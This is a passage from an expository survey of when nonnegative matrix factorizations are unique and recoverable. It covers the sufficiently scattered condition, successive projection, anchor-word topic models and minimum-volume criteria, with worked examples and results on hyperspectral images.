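Even with H in hand, checking the SSC is difficult. By duality, the containment part fails if some vector x has a nonnegative inner product with every code but satisfies x₁ + … + xᵣ < ‖x‖. After a simple preliminary test, we can scale x to sum to one and solve

maximize ‖x‖ subject to x₁ + … + xᵣ = 1 and Hᵀx ≥ 0.

The unit vectors always meet these constraints and have length one. The SSC holds if every other permitted vector is shorter.

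In the six-code example, the permitted vectors form another hexagon. Its corners are the three unit vectors and the three arrangements of (−α, 1, 1)/(2 − α). When α = 0.3, these arrangements have length 0.85, so the SSC holds. When α = 0.7, they have length 1.21, so the SSC fails. At α = 1/2, their length is exactly 1, and they are the columns of the matrix Q that produced the alternative factorization.

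With three components, one can list all the corners. But their number can grow exponentially with r, and a search that moves from corner to corner may stop at one that is farther from the origin than its neighbors but not the farthest overall. Maximizing distance from the origin over a region with flat sides is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Checking the SSC is NP-hard for the same reason.

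Gillis and Luce handle the problem in two stages. They first test whether the center of every wall lies in the cone of the codes, which requires solving only r systems of linear inequalities. If any center lies outside the cone, the SSC fails. If all lie inside, no coordinate of x can exceed 1, and Gillis and Luce prove that one can also ignore coordinates below −1 without missing a violation.

Gillis and Luce then give the bounded problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimization program. Gurobi replaces products of variables with linear bounds, splits the region into smaller boxes where the bounds are tighter, and discards boxes that cannot contain a better solution. It can stop as soon as it finds a vector of length greater than one. To check the contact part, they request r + 1 solutions, so that Gurobi will return any solution besides the r unit vectors.

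In random tests with up to ten components, the check took at most 1.1 seconds on average with 5r codes and 6.3 seconds with 10r. With 20 components and 200 codes of six nonzero entries each, all 20 runs reached the five-minute limit. A run that times out still provides some evidence for the SSC, because Gurobi has searched part of the region without finding a violation.

They also tested five hyperspectral images, which record each pixel's brightness at more than 150 wavelengths. The atoms are the spectra of materials on the ground, and the codes give the proportions of the materials in each pixel.

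| Image | Pixels | Components | Zeros in H | Wall centers covered? | SSC? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samson | 9,025 | 3 | 40% | no | no | under 0.1 s |
| Terrain | 153,500 | 4 | 40% | yes | no | 2 s |
| Jasper Ridge | 10,000 | 4 | 45% | yes | yes | 0.5 s |
| Urban | 94,249 | 6 | 50% | yes | yes | 9 s |
| San Diego airport | 160,000 | 7 | 53% | yes | yes | 14 s |

The number of components thus matters far more than the number of pixels. Gillis and Luce describe the three successes as the first guarantees of identifiability for NMFs of real hyperspectral images. Because the guarantees rely on a minimum-volume criterion, Gillis and Luce needed to check only the codes. The guarantees apply to the product of the computed factors, not to the original noisy image, so they do not establish that the true proportions of the materials satisfied the SSC.

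### Zeros in real data

The two-factor theorem requires at least r(r − 1) exact zeros in each factor. Opinions differ on how restrictive this is. Huang (2016), in *Constrained Matrix and Tensor Factorization*, describes the SSC as easy to satisfy in practice, but according to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), the two factors are unlikely to both satisfy it in practice. The codes usually satisfy it because they tend to be sparse, but the dictionary is not sparse in hyperspectral imaging, recommender systems and many imaging problems.

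The simulations support Huang for factors that have many zeros in varied positions, but they don't show whether a real dictionary is such a factor. Topic models are a favorable case because a topic can give zero probability to many words. Spectra are an unfavorable case because, as Fu and colleagues note, many materials reflect some light at every wavelength. *Iterative Geometric Structure Guided Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Scheme* applies the theorem to gene-expression data from mixed tissue, on the grounds that separability of both factors is too strong an assumption. But if every tissue sample contains some of every cell type, the proportions contain no zeros, and the SSC fails too.

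Replacing zeros with very small entries is enough to destroy exact uniqueness. If a component appears in every data point, even faintly, H fails the support condition from the previous section. But if these entries are small enough, all exact factorizations still lie close to the original one. This follows from the noise theorem of Laurberg and colleagues, because we can treat such data as a small perturbation of data with exact zeros.

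### An extension to tensors

A nonnegative tensor decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of components, each a product of nonnegative vectors, one for each index. Tensors often have unique decompositions even when the vectors' entries can be negative. Wang and Yuan ask how much nonnegativity adds to this uniqueness.

Their criterion must hold for every set S of two or more components. Let β(S) be the dimension that the components' vectors span, minus one, added up over the indices. An existing theorem by Lovitz and Petrov guarantees uniqueness if β(S) ≥ 2|S| − 1 for every S, where |S| is the number of components in S. Wang and Yuan prove that for nonnegative decompositions it is enough that

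β(S) + τ(S) ≥ 2|S| − 1,

where τ(S) measures how strongly the zeros keep the components apart. Nonnegative components cannot cancel, so an alternative decomposition can only exchange material between components whose supports overlap in the right way. τ(S) is the smallest number of dimensions one would have to add to the vectors' spans to connect all the components in S through such overlaps. If no addition would connect them, τ(S) is infinite.

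In one example, a 2 × 2 × 2 table has ones at positions (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1) and zeros elsewhere. For all three components together, β is 3, which falls short of the 5 that the older criterion requires. But τ is infinite, so the nonnegative decomposition into three components is unique. This also follows directly from the positions of the ones. The support of a component is always a rectangular block, and any block that contains two of the ones also contains a zero. A component with that support would be positive where the table is zero, and the other components could not cancel it because they are nonnegative. Each component must therefore have a single nonzero entry, at the position of one of the ones. If negative entries are allowed, the same table has infinitely many decompositions into three components.

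Wang and Yuan also tested random sparse tensors with five components. In the most favorable setting, the share of cases in which their criterion established uniqueness was 60 percentage points higher than with the older one. They separately examined 5,621 tensors that failed the new criterion and found a different nonnegative decomposition for 98% of them. The criterion seems close to necessary for sparse tensors of this kind.

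For matrices, the criterion reduces to separability of both factors and is much less powerful. β(S) is then at most 2|S| − 2, so the dimensions alone are never enough. But we can recognize the condition from the data alone. It holds exactly when we can choose r rows and r columns of X that intersect in a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries, up to reordering. Each component is then the product of one chosen column and the matching row, divided by the entry where they cross.

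The three-pixel example with all four images illustrates the formula. In the image (1, 0, 1), the first pixel is lit and the second is not, while in (0, 1, 1) the reverse is true. The column (1, 0, 1) is the first atom, and its coefficients are the first pixel's brightness values across the four images, which form the row (2, 1, 0, 1). The column and row cross at an entry of 1, so no division is needed.

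The six-code example with α = 0.3 satisfies the SSC but not this criterion, since none of its codes contains only one component. Wang and Yuan leave open which of the broader uniqueness conditions for matrices have counterparts for tensors.

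## Which nonnegative factorizations can be recovered efficiently?

Finding an NMF is NP-hard in general, and knowing that the factorization is unique does not provide a way to find it. The best-known exception is separable data, in which each atom appears alone in at least one data point. Simple algorithms can factor such data in polynomial time, and they still recover the factorization approximately when the data contain a little noise.

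### Atoms as corners

As before, we can scale every data point and every atom so that its entries sum to one. Every data point then lies in the convex hull of the atoms, the set of all their weighted averages. Under separability, each corner of this hull is a data point, so we can find the dictionary by finding the corners of the data's convex hull. We then get the codes by solving a small least-squares problem for each data point.

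Remote-sensing researchers call such a corner a pure pixel, because it shows only one material. In a collection of texts, it would be a document about a single topic. The same idea can apply to the rows of X, in which case each component needs a row where it alone appears, such as a word that appears in only one topic.

Separable codes alone do not make an NMF unique. In the three-pixel counterexample of Laurberg and colleagues, the single pixels form an alternative dictionary, but a corner-finding algorithm never returns them because they are not data points. Only one factorization has atoms that are all corners of the data, and the algorithm finds it.

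### Testing each point with a linear program

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for separable data. They describe it for the rows of X, but it works the same way for the columns:

1. Scale the data points to sum to one.
2. For each point, set aside any exact copies and use a linear program to test whether the point is a weighted average of the remaining points. If it isn't, call it a loner.
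3. Take one copy of each loner as an atom, and solve for the codes.

A data point that mixes several atoms is never a loner, because it is an average of those atoms and they are also in the data. An atom can fail to be a loner only if it is an average of the other atoms, and then the factorization doesn't need it. The algorithm solves one linear program for each of the n data points, whereas trying every set of r points would take about nʳ steps.

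Noise separates points that were exact copies, so the test needs a tolerance. Suppose that noise moves each scaled point by at most ε in ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in its entries. Let α be the smallest ℓ1 distance from an atom to the convex hull of the others. The algorithm now ignores all points within 5ε/α + 2ε of the one it is testing, and calls that point a loner if it is more than 2ε from the convex hull of the remaining points. It then groups nearby loners and keeps one from each group. If 20ε/α + 13ε < α, the result reproduces every data point to within 10ε/α + 7ε.

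For α = 1, this allows noise of up to 1/33, or about 3%. For α = 0.1, it allows only about 0.05%.

*Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Vavasis, 2012) points out that the method is impractical for large data sets. A hyperspectral image can have a million pixels, which would require solving a million linear programs, each with about a million variables. The user must also know ε and α in advance, and α depends on the unknown dictionary.

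### Successive projection

The successive projection algorithm replaces the linear programs with a search for the longest vector. It repeats two steps r times:

1. Select the data point with the greatest length.
2. Subtract from every data point its component in the direction of the selected one.

In the following example, the atoms are A = (4, 0, 0), B = (2, 3, 0) and C = (1, 1, 2). The data also include D, the average of A and B, and E, the average of B and C.

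| Data point | Squared length at the start | After removing A's direction | After also removing B's remaining direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (4, 0, 0) | **16** | 0 | 0 |
| B = (2, 3, 0) | 13 | **9** | 0 |
| C = (1, 1, 2) | 6 | 5 | **4** |
| D = (3, 1.5, 0) | 11.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| E = (1.5, 2, 1) | 7.25 | 5 | 1 |

The algorithm selects A, B and C, in that order. It skips D, a mixture of A and B, because projecting out A and B reduces D to zero. Without the projections, it would select the three longest points, which are A, B and D.

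The proof for noiseless data uses the fact that an average of different vectors is shorter than the longest of them. The first selected point must therefore be an atom. The projection maps that atom to zero and leaves every code unchanged, so the data are now mixtures of the remaining atoms and the zero vector. If the atoms are linearly independent, the remaining ones stay independent after the projection, and the argument applies again.

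This proof does not require nonnegative atoms. Gillis and Vavasis note that W can be any matrix with linearly independent columns, as long as the entries of each code are nonnegative and sum to at most one. Nonnegative data can always be scaled to satisfy the bound on the sums, but if the dictionary has negative entries, the bound has to be assumed.

The algorithm takes about 6mnr arithmetic operations for n data points with m coordinates each, so the number of operations grows linearly with the number of points. It is sensitive to outliers because a single corrupted point far from the rest is a corner.

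### How much noise is too much?

The guarantee for noisy data depends on how close the atoms are to being linearly dependent. Let K be the length of the longest atom, σ the smallest singular value of W, and κ = K/σ. If the atoms are perpendicular and equally long, κ is 1. It grows without limit as one atom approaches a combination of the others. Gillis and Vavasis assume that noise moves each data point by a distance of at most ε, and prove that if

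ε < σ · min(1/(2√(r − 1)), 1/4) / (1 + 80κ²),

then successive projection finds every atom to within ε(1 + 80κ²). Up to constants, it tolerates noise of size σ/(√r κ²) and amplifies the noise by κ².

The theorem's constants are pessimistic. For up to five perpendicular atoms of length one, it allows noise of up to about 0.003 and guarantees an error of at most 81 times the noise. If the longest atom still has length one but κ is 10, the noise limit falls to about 0.000003 and the error bound rises to 8,001 times the noise. The linear-programming method has better guarantees, with a noise limit proportional to α² and an error bound proportional to ε/α, but it takes far longer.

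For more than a decade, it was unclear whether the factor κ² was inherent to the algorithm or only an artifact of the proof. Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*, showed that it is inherent to the algorithm when there are three or more atoms. Their example uses the atoms (1, 0, 0), (0, ½, −δ) and (½, ½, δ), where δ is small and κ is roughly 1/δ.

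The first atom is the longest, so the algorithm selects it and removes the first coordinate. The other two become (½, −δ) and (½, δ), which almost coincide. Consider a mixture of the second atom with a small share t of the third. After the projection, it is only about 4tδ² shorter than the second atom, although its true distance from that atom is about t/2. Noise of size ε can hide a length difference of 2ε, so the algorithm can select a mixture with t = ε/(2δ²) in the second round, an error of about ε/(4δ²). For δ = 0.1, this is 25 times the noise.

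The first selected atom is more reliable. Barbarino and Gillis prove that its error is at most 33κε if ε is at most σ/(8κ), and a similar bound holds for both atoms when there are only two. They also analyze variants that first transform the data to make the atoms less nearly dependent:

| Method | Tolerated noise, up to constants | Error, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Successive projection, three or more atoms | σ/(√r κ²) | κ²ε |
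| Successive projection, two atoms | σ/κ | κε |
| Successive projection run twice, with the first result used to transform the data | σ/(√r κ²) | κε |
| Transformation by the smallest ellipsoid, centered at the origin, that contains the data | σ/(r√r) | κε |

Earlier work had proved the bounds for the last two methods, and Barbarino and Gillis show that these error bounds also cannot be improved by more than constant factors. Running the algorithm twice is a remedy that only doubles the computation.

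When each code sums to exactly one, another remedy is to subtract the first selected point from all the others instead of projecting. This helps when the atoms form a well-shaped triangle that lies almost in a plane through the origin. For the atoms (−1, −1, δ), (1, 0, δ) and (0, 1, δ), κ is roughly 1/δ, but after the subtraction it is √5 for any δ.

### More atoms than dimensions

Successive projection can't find more atoms than the rank of W, because after that many projections every data point is zero. For example, the four columns of the 4 × 4 matrix of rank 3 from the earlier sections are the corners of a square, so all four pass the loner test, but successive projection stops after finding three.

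*Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation* (Gillis, 2013) changes the projection step. The algorithm compares each data point with its nearest point in the convex hull of the selected atoms and the origin, then selects the data point with the largest remaining difference. On the 4 × 4 matrix, it finds all four columns. The fourth column is a linear combination of the other three with one negative weight, so it lies outside their hull.

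The method also provably tolerates some noise for certain dictionaries with linearly dependent atoms. Separability can therefore make an overcomplete dictionary identifiable if no atom is a mixture of the others and each appears by itself in the data. Even then, a data point may have several possible codes.

### Topic models and anchor words

In a topic model, each atom is a topic, described by the probability of every word in the vocabulary. Each document mixes the topics in proportions that sum to one. If each column of X contains the word probabilities for one document, then X = WH, with topics in W and proportions in H. We observe only the words of each document, which the model treats as random draws from the corresponding column of X.

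A topic's anchor word has positive probability in that topic and zero probability in all the others. In *Learning Topic Models*, Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012) suggest "soccer" as a possible anchor word for sports. A sports article need not contain the word, but any article that does must be at least partly about sports. If every topic has an anchor word, W is separable, and the corners are among the rows of X.

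Individual documents are too short for the algorithms above. In a New York Times collection with a vocabulary of 15,000 words, the average article has 298 words, so at least 98% of its word counts are zero. More articles don't help directly, because each adds an equally noisy column.

Arora, Ge and Moitra therefore count how often pairs of words occur in the same document. If P is the matrix of probabilities for such pairs, then

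P = WRWᵀ,

where R records how often pairs of topics occur together. P has a fixed size, and every new document makes the estimate of it more accurate. This makes it possible to recover the topics even when no document is long enough to reveal its own proportions. The number of documents that their theorem requires can grow with the sixth power of both the number of topics and 1/p, where p is the smallest probability of an anchor word in its topic. If the anchor words are half as frequent, the bound can increase 64-fold.

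### The practical anchor algorithm

The earlier 2012 algorithm was slow because it solved a linear program for every word. It also inverted a noisy matrix, which often produced negative probabilities. *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2012; published at a 2013 conference) replaced both the linear programs and the matrix inversion.

1. **Count pairs.** Estimate P and scale each row to sum to one. The row for a word then gives the probability of every other word, given that the first one has occurred.
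2. **Find the anchors.** Select the row farthest from the origin, and then repeatedly add the row farthest from the span of those already selected. Afterwards, go through the anchors once more, replacing each with the row farthest from the span of the others.
3. **Decompose the other words.** Write each word's row as closely as possible as a weighted average of the anchor rows. The weights estimate how likely each topic is to have produced an occurrence of that word.
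4. **Recover the topics.** Use Bayes' rule to turn these weights into the probability of each word within each topic.

Suppose, for example, that the row for "penalty" is 0.75 times the row for "soccer" plus 0.25 times the row for "senator." Three quarters of the occurrences of "penalty" come from sports and the rest from politics. If "penalty" makes up 0.2% of all words and each topic accounts for half of the text, its probability is 0.75 × 0.002/0.5 = 0.3% in sports and 0.1% in politics.

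The paper compares the algorithm with Gibbs sampling, a standard method that repeatedly reassigns words to topics at random according to how well they fit. Training with the squared-error version of step 3 took between 33 and 50 seconds for every size of synthetic corpus, while the time for Gibbs sampling grew in proportion to the corpus size. The new algorithm was at least ten times faster overall.

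To measure accuracy, the researchers fitted 100 topics to real articles and generated artificial documents from those topics, so they knew the true topics. Gibbs sampling was more accurate on smaller corpora, and the anchor algorithm on larger ones. Both became less accurate when the topics were correlated, although the anchor algorithm's theoretical guarantee covers correlated topics.

On real articles, Gibbs sampling predicted unseen documents slightly better than the anchor algorithm did. The anchor algorithm's topics were more coherent, meaning that each topic's main words tended to occur in the same documents, but different topics had more main words in common.

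### Do anchor words exist?

Researchers were at first optimistic that separability holds in practice. In 2011, Arora and colleagues wrote that topics fitted to real data usually satisfy it, citing a personal communication from David Blei, a co-inventor of latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), the most popular topic model. *Learning Topic Models* repeats the claim and argues that anchor words are plausible because a vocabulary contains thousands of words, while a typical model has only 50 to 100 topics.

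The experiments with the practical algorithm, by contrast, indicate that topics fitted to real text lacked exact anchor words. The original recovery method made errors even when the researchers gave it the exact matrix P for these topics. The error fell to zero when they added an artificial word to each topic that occurred in no other topic.

This result is limited evidence about language because methods for fitting LDA usually give every word at least a tiny probability in every topic, which rules out exact anchors. It is more useful to ask whether some words are close enough to being anchors. The 2011 noise guarantee covers approximate anchors, but even in the favorable case α = 1, it allows at most a few percent of an anchor's occurrences to come from other topics.

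Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Topic Models* (a different paper with the same main title), argue that real topics easily violate separability because they are correlated and share keywords. Topics can share keywords and still be separable, since each needs only one word of its own. But such an anchor word may be rare, and the theory then requires many more documents. In the New York Times experiment, where the two methods' topics differed, the anchor algorithm tended to favor more specific words, such as the name of the Anaheim Angels baseball team where Gibbs sampling had "pitch." The team's name is a better anchor than "pitch," but it occurs less often.

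The evidence thus supports approximate anchor words for distinct topics but gives little reason to expect them for closely related ones. *A fast algorithm with minimax optimal guarantees for topic models* (2018) addresses the borderline cases by defining "quasi-anchor" words, which belong almost entirely to one topic. Its analysis guarantees that the algorithm finds exactly the true anchor words if there are no quasi-anchors. The algorithm also estimates the number of topics, which the practical algorithm requires the user to choose.

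### Topics without anchors

One way to avoid anchor words is to count triples of words instead of pairs, which gives a tensor. But triples require much more data, and the standard uniqueness result for them assumes that topics are uncorrelated. Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos (2016), in *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling*, keep the pair matrix P. Among all factorizations P = WRWᵀ with nonnegative topics that each sum to one, they choose the one with the smallest |det R|. They prove that this recovers the true topics if the rank of P equals the number of topics and W satisfies the sufficiently scattered condition.

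The reason is the determinant bound from the proof of the two-factor theorem. Any alternative has topics WQ and a topic matrix Q⁻¹R(Q⁻¹)ᵀ, whose determinant is det R/(det Q)². The original and alternative topics each sum to one, so the columns of Q do too, and the bound gives |det Q| ≤ 1. The alternative's determinant is therefore at least as large as det R in absolute value, with equality only if Q is a permutation matrix.

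The theorem needs no scattering condition on the documents' topic proportions because it uses the determinant criterion instead. The topics can be correlated, as long as R is invertible.

Minimizing det R is a non-convex problem. One can write P = BBᵀ, where B has as many columns as there are topics, and look for topics of the form W = BM. Then det R = 1/(det M)², so minimizing det R means maximizing |det M| while keeping BM nonnegative with columns that sum to one. The determinant is linear in each column of M when the others are fixed, so one can improve M one column at a time by solving small linear programs. Each step is easy, but the final answer is not guaranteed to be optimal.

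Huang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of news stories, TDT2 and Reuters-21578. They report that it compared very favorably with earlier methods on topic coherence, similarity between topics, and accuracy in grouping documents. These measures assess how useful the topics are. The true topics in real news are unknown, so the tests cannot show whether the method recovered them.

### The statistical price of dropping anchors

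Chen and colleagues instead put the scattering condition on H, the documents' topic proportions. They prove that if H satisfies it, the topics are identifiable as the corners of the smallest simplex that contains the documents' word probabilities, for any vocabulary size and number of topics.

Real documents only provide samples from those probabilities, so their estimator uses a likelihood. For each candidate set of topics, it averages the probability of the observed words over all possible topic proportions, weighting them equally. If the topics lie far apart, this average includes many mixtures that resemble none of the documents, which lowers the likelihood. The estimator therefore favors small simplexes without computing a volume. It is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the topics in LDA with a uniform prior on the proportions, which Chen and colleagues see as part of the reason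 LDA works well.

They prove that the error of this estimator is at most of order √(log max(n, d)/n), where n is the number of words per document and d is the number of documents. Methods that assume anchor words can achieve an error of order 1/√(nd). For 10,000 documents of 300 words each, these expressions are about 0.18 and 0.0006, though unknown constants multiply both, so these values are not actual errors. With anchor words, more documents reduce the error even if each one is short, while the bound without anchor words improves only if the documents become longer.

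Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of locating a boundary. With anchor words, the problem becomes a search for particular rows, whose entries become more accurate as the corpus grows. Without anchors, one has to infer the edges of the simplex from the documents near them, and each document is a small, noisy sample of words.

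## Can conditions on the codes alone be enough?

The two-factor theorem requires at least r(r − 1) zeros in the dictionary, but the spectra of materials that reflect some light at every wavelength have none. We can drop this requirement if we choose, among the exact factorizations, the one whose dictionary has the smallest volume. This recovers the true dictionary whenever the codes satisfy the sufficiently scattered condition (SSC). The dictionary can be any matrix with linearly independent columns.

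### The smallest simplex around the data

The minimum-volume criterion is to

minimize det(WᵀW) subject to X = WH, H ≥ 0, and each column of H summing to one.

The constraints place every data point in the convex hull of the atoms. The square root of det(WᵀW), divided by r!, is the volume of the simplex whose corners are the atoms and the origin. When r equals the rank of X, the atoms of every exact fit lie in the same affine subspace, so minimizing this volume also minimizes the size of the simplex formed by the atoms alone. With three atoms, this means finding the smallest triangle that contains the data.

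*Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vu Thanh and Gillis, 2026) traces the idea to a 1981 geology paper by Full, Ehrlich and Klovan and to Craig's 1994 work on remote sensing. Craig believed that a tightly fitting simplex would recover the true materials even if every pixel showed a mixture. Algorithms based on this belief worked well for years before anyone knew why. *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2014) proved that the criterion recovers the materials if the pixels are not too heavily mixed or too asymmetrically spread. Fu and others proved a similar theorem at about the same time, using the SSC.

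The six arrangements of 1, α and 0 from the earlier sections show when Craig's belief holds. Scaled to sum to one, these codes are the corners of a hexagon. Three of its sides lie along the sides of the true triangle. Extending the other three until they meet gives an upside-down triangle that also contains all the data. Its area is ((2 − α)/(1 + α))² times that of the true triangle, whatever the three atoms are.

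| α | Area of the upside-down triangle, relative to the true one | SSC? | Does the criterion recover the true atoms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.71 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | no | no, the two triangles tie |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | no | no, the true triangle is too large |

The last row shows that the minimum-volume criterion can exclude the true dictionary, whereas plain NMF would keep it as one of several candidates.

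### The proof

Suppose that X = WH, where r is the rank of X, each code sums to one, and H satisfies the SSC. Then every solution of the minimum-volume problem has the atoms of W, possibly in another order. To prove this theorem, we compare WH with any other exact factorization (WQ)(RH) that meets the constraints, where R = Q⁻¹.

1. The new codes RH are nonnegative, so each row of R lies in the dual of the codes' cone. As in the proof of the two-factor theorem, its entries therefore sum to at least its length.
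2. The old and new codes all sum to one, and the old codes span all r dimensions, so each column of R sums to one and the row sums average one. As before, Hadamard's inequality (|det R| is at most the product of the row lengths) and the inequality about averages then give |det R| ≤ 1.
3. For the new dictionary, the value of the criterion is det(WᵀW)/(det R)², which is at least det(WᵀW). No other dictionary is smaller than the true one.
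4. If another dictionary is equally small, |det R| = 1 and every inequality above holds with equality. Each row of R then has both sum and length equal to one, and the contact part of the SSC forces it to be a unit vector. Since R is invertible, it is a permutation matrix.

The argument does not use the signs of the entries in W. In the proof of the two-factor theorem, the codes gave |det Q⁻¹| ≤ 1, and the nonnegative, well-scattered dictionary gave |det Q| ≤ 1. Here the codes give the same bound, but |det Q| ≤ 1 holds because we choose a dictionary whose volume is no larger than that of the true one. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* therefore remarks that semi-NMF would be a more accurate name for the model.

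The SSC implies that the true atoms have the smallest possible volume, so we don't have to assume it. But infinitely many larger dictionaries also fit the data exactly, so we still need the minimum-volume criterion to rule them out.

### What should sum to one?

The criterion is useless without some normalization, because we can keep halving all the atoms and doubling all the codes, which shrinks the volume each time without changing WH.

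Requiring each code to sum to one prevents this, but it is an assumption about the data. It is reasonable when the codes are the proportions of materials in a pixel. For other data, one can divide each data point by the sum of its entries, as in the earlier sections, but this works only if the atoms are nonnegative, because with signed atoms the entries can sum to zero. Even for nonnegative data, the division can amplify the noise in data points with small entries.

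Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, moved the constraint from the columns of H to its rows, so that each component's coefficients sum to one across the data set. We can always arrange this by rescaling the atoms, whatever their signs. The proof becomes shorter, because every row of R then sums to exactly one and step 2 no longer needs the inequality about averages. But the criterion no longer measures a simplex around the data.

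Fu and colleagues say this change involves no loss of generality, but Vu Thanh and Gillis point out that rescaling the rows of H can destroy the SSC. In their example, the codes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.4, 0, 0.6), (0, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) satisfy the SSC. If the data contain ten copies of the last point, the cone of the codes stays the same, but the third component's coefficients add up to 9.2 and those of the other two to 2.4 each. Dividing each row by its total pulls the codes away from the third axis, so they no longer surround the round cone. For one dictionary, the row version of the criterion then rates a wrong answer with det(WᵀW) = 0.41 as better than the true one, which has det(WᵀW) = 1.

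Greater abundance can thus make a material harder to identify, unless the data include a pure pixel of it. The theorem of Fu and colleagues is still correct, but it requires the SSC to hold for the rescaled codes.

We can also require each atom to sum to one, as the anchor-free topic model in the previous section does. The columns of Q and R then sum to one as well, and the proof above applies unchanged. This requirement is natural for topics, but an atom whose entries sum to zero cannot meet it.

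### How much noise can the criterion tolerate?

Noise pushes some data points outside the true simplex, so a simplex that contains every data point can be far too large. A natural remedy is to require only that WH come within ε of each data point, where ε is the farthest that noise moves any point. Lin and colleagues left the noisy case to future work, and it remained open until *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* in 2025.

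The SSC alone guarantees nothing here. For any positive noise level, one can find codes that satisfy it and data for which the smallest dictionary is far from the true one. What matters is by how much the codes exceed the condition. The expanded SSC measures this margin with a parameter p, and requires the cone of the codes to contain every nonnegative vector x with

x₁ + … + xᵣ ≥ p‖x‖.

These vectors fill the orthant at p = 1, where the condition is separability, and form the round cone of the SSC at p = √(r − 1). With three or more components, codes satisfy the SSC exactly when they satisfy the expanded condition for some p below √(r − 1). For the six codes with α = 0.3, the smallest such p is about 1.27, roughly a third of the way from √2 to 1.

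Let q² = r − p², let σ and ‖W‖ be the smallest and largest singular values of the true dictionary, and let C be a constant that the theorem does not specify. If ε is small enough, the error in every atom is at most

C ‖W‖ √( ε r^(7/2) p² / (σ q² min(q² − 1, 1)) ).

As p approaches √(r − 1), q² approaches 1, so the bound grows without limit and the noise that the theorem permits shrinks to zero. Because the bound depends on the square root of the noise, reducing the noise by a factor of 100 reduces the bound only by a factor of 10.

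A separate theorem covers nearly separable codes, where p − 1 is at most a constant divided by r. It bounds the error by a constant times ‖W*‖(r√r ε/σ + r(p − 1)), where W* is the estimated dictionary. This bound is linear in the noise, but its last term remains even without noise. The square-root bound is therefore more useful for very small noise, unless p = 1.

For separable data, the bound on noise amplification is about r√r κ for the minimum-volume criterion and κ² for successive projection, where r is the number of atoms and κ measures how close they are to linear dependence. With five atoms, minimum volume has the smaller bound once κ exceeds about 11. But successive projection after an ellipsoid transformation amplifies noise only by about κ, so minimum volume is mainly useful when the data contain no pure points. Nobody has shown whether the new minimum-volume bounds are tight.

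All these guarantees concern the best solution, but finding the smallest simplex around a set of points is NP-hard in general. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for separable data and for up to four atoms, but it is not known whether the expanded SSC makes the general problem easier.

A statistical model gives another reason to look for the smallest simplex. If the data points are drawn uniformly from the true simplex, the smallest simplex that contains them is the maximum-likelihood estimate, as Li, Guo and Zeng (2026) note in *Scalable Minimum-Volume Simplex Estimation with Non-asymptotic Analysis*. Halving the error of this estimate takes roughly twice as many points, while the best explicit guarantee for a polynomial-time method requires about four times as many. Li and colleagues generate the codes with a small neural network, which let them process 100 million synthetic points, but their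 theory does not guarantee that training reaches the best solution.

### Making the codes large instead

For exact data, minimizing the volume of the dictionary is the same as maximizing the volume of the codes, det(HHᵀ). Replacing W with WQ and H with Q⁻¹H multiplies det(WᵀW) by (det Q)² and divides det(HHᵀ) by the same number. The dictionary with the smallest volume therefore goes with the codes with the largest volume, so both criteria identify the factors under the same condition.

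With noisy data, the two criteria behave differently. Both methods then balance volume against fitting error, and Vu Thanh and Gillis show how minimizing volume can distort the dictionary. In the Samson image, water is much darker than soil or trees, so shrinking its spectrum reduces the volume with little loss of accuracy. A modest weight on volume set the water spectrum to zero at 24 wavelengths, although water reflects some light at all of them. In another image, Moffett, a large weight set one atom entirely to zero.

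Maximum-volume NMF avoids such collapses and gives more control over sparsity. As the weight on volume increases, the codes become sparser, until each pixel is assigned only one material. In this limit, every material gets the same number of pixels, even if the scene is mostly forest. Vu Thanh and Gillis therefore propose a normalized variant that scales each component's row of H to length one before measuring the volume. It allows materials to have different numbers of pixels and doesn't require codes to sum to one, but nobody has proved that it is identifiable.

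They tested the methods on mixtures of five known spectra at three noise levels, and measured the error of the worst-recovered spectrum. When the codes summed to one, maximum volume was the most accurate, followed by the normalized variant. When random changes in brightness broke this rule, the normalized variant was more accurate than minimum volume. It also separated water, soil and trees better than the other two methods on the Samson and Moffett images. These images are weaker evidence than the mixtures, because the reference answers for them are estimates.

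Minimum volume has an advantage when the user asks for too many atoms. On Samson, which has three main materials, a well-tuned minimum-volume method given six atoms reduced the extra three to zero. In the normalized variant, the extra atoms represented varieties of tree and soil, which is helpful if those varieties are real.

Abdolali, Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *Dual Simplex Volume Maximization for Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, work with the simplex's facets instead of its vertices. They move a chosen point to the origin and take the set of vectors whose inner product with every data point is at most one. Each simplex around the data corresponds to a simplex inside this set, and they look for the inner simplex with the largest volume. Under the SSC, this simplex is unique if the chosen point is the average of the true atoms. Since that average is unknown, their final method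 also optimizes the point.

### Codes that can be negative

The determinant proof requires the codes to lie in a known region, but that region does not have to be part of the nonnegative orthant. In *Polytopic Matrix Factorization*, Tatli and Erdogan (2022) use a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. They maximize det(HHᵀ) over exact factorizations whose codes lie in the polytope. They replace the round cone with the largest ellipsoid that fits in the polytope. The convex hull of the codes must contain this ellipsoid, and the hull's boundary may touch the ellipsoid's surface only where the polytope's boundary does.

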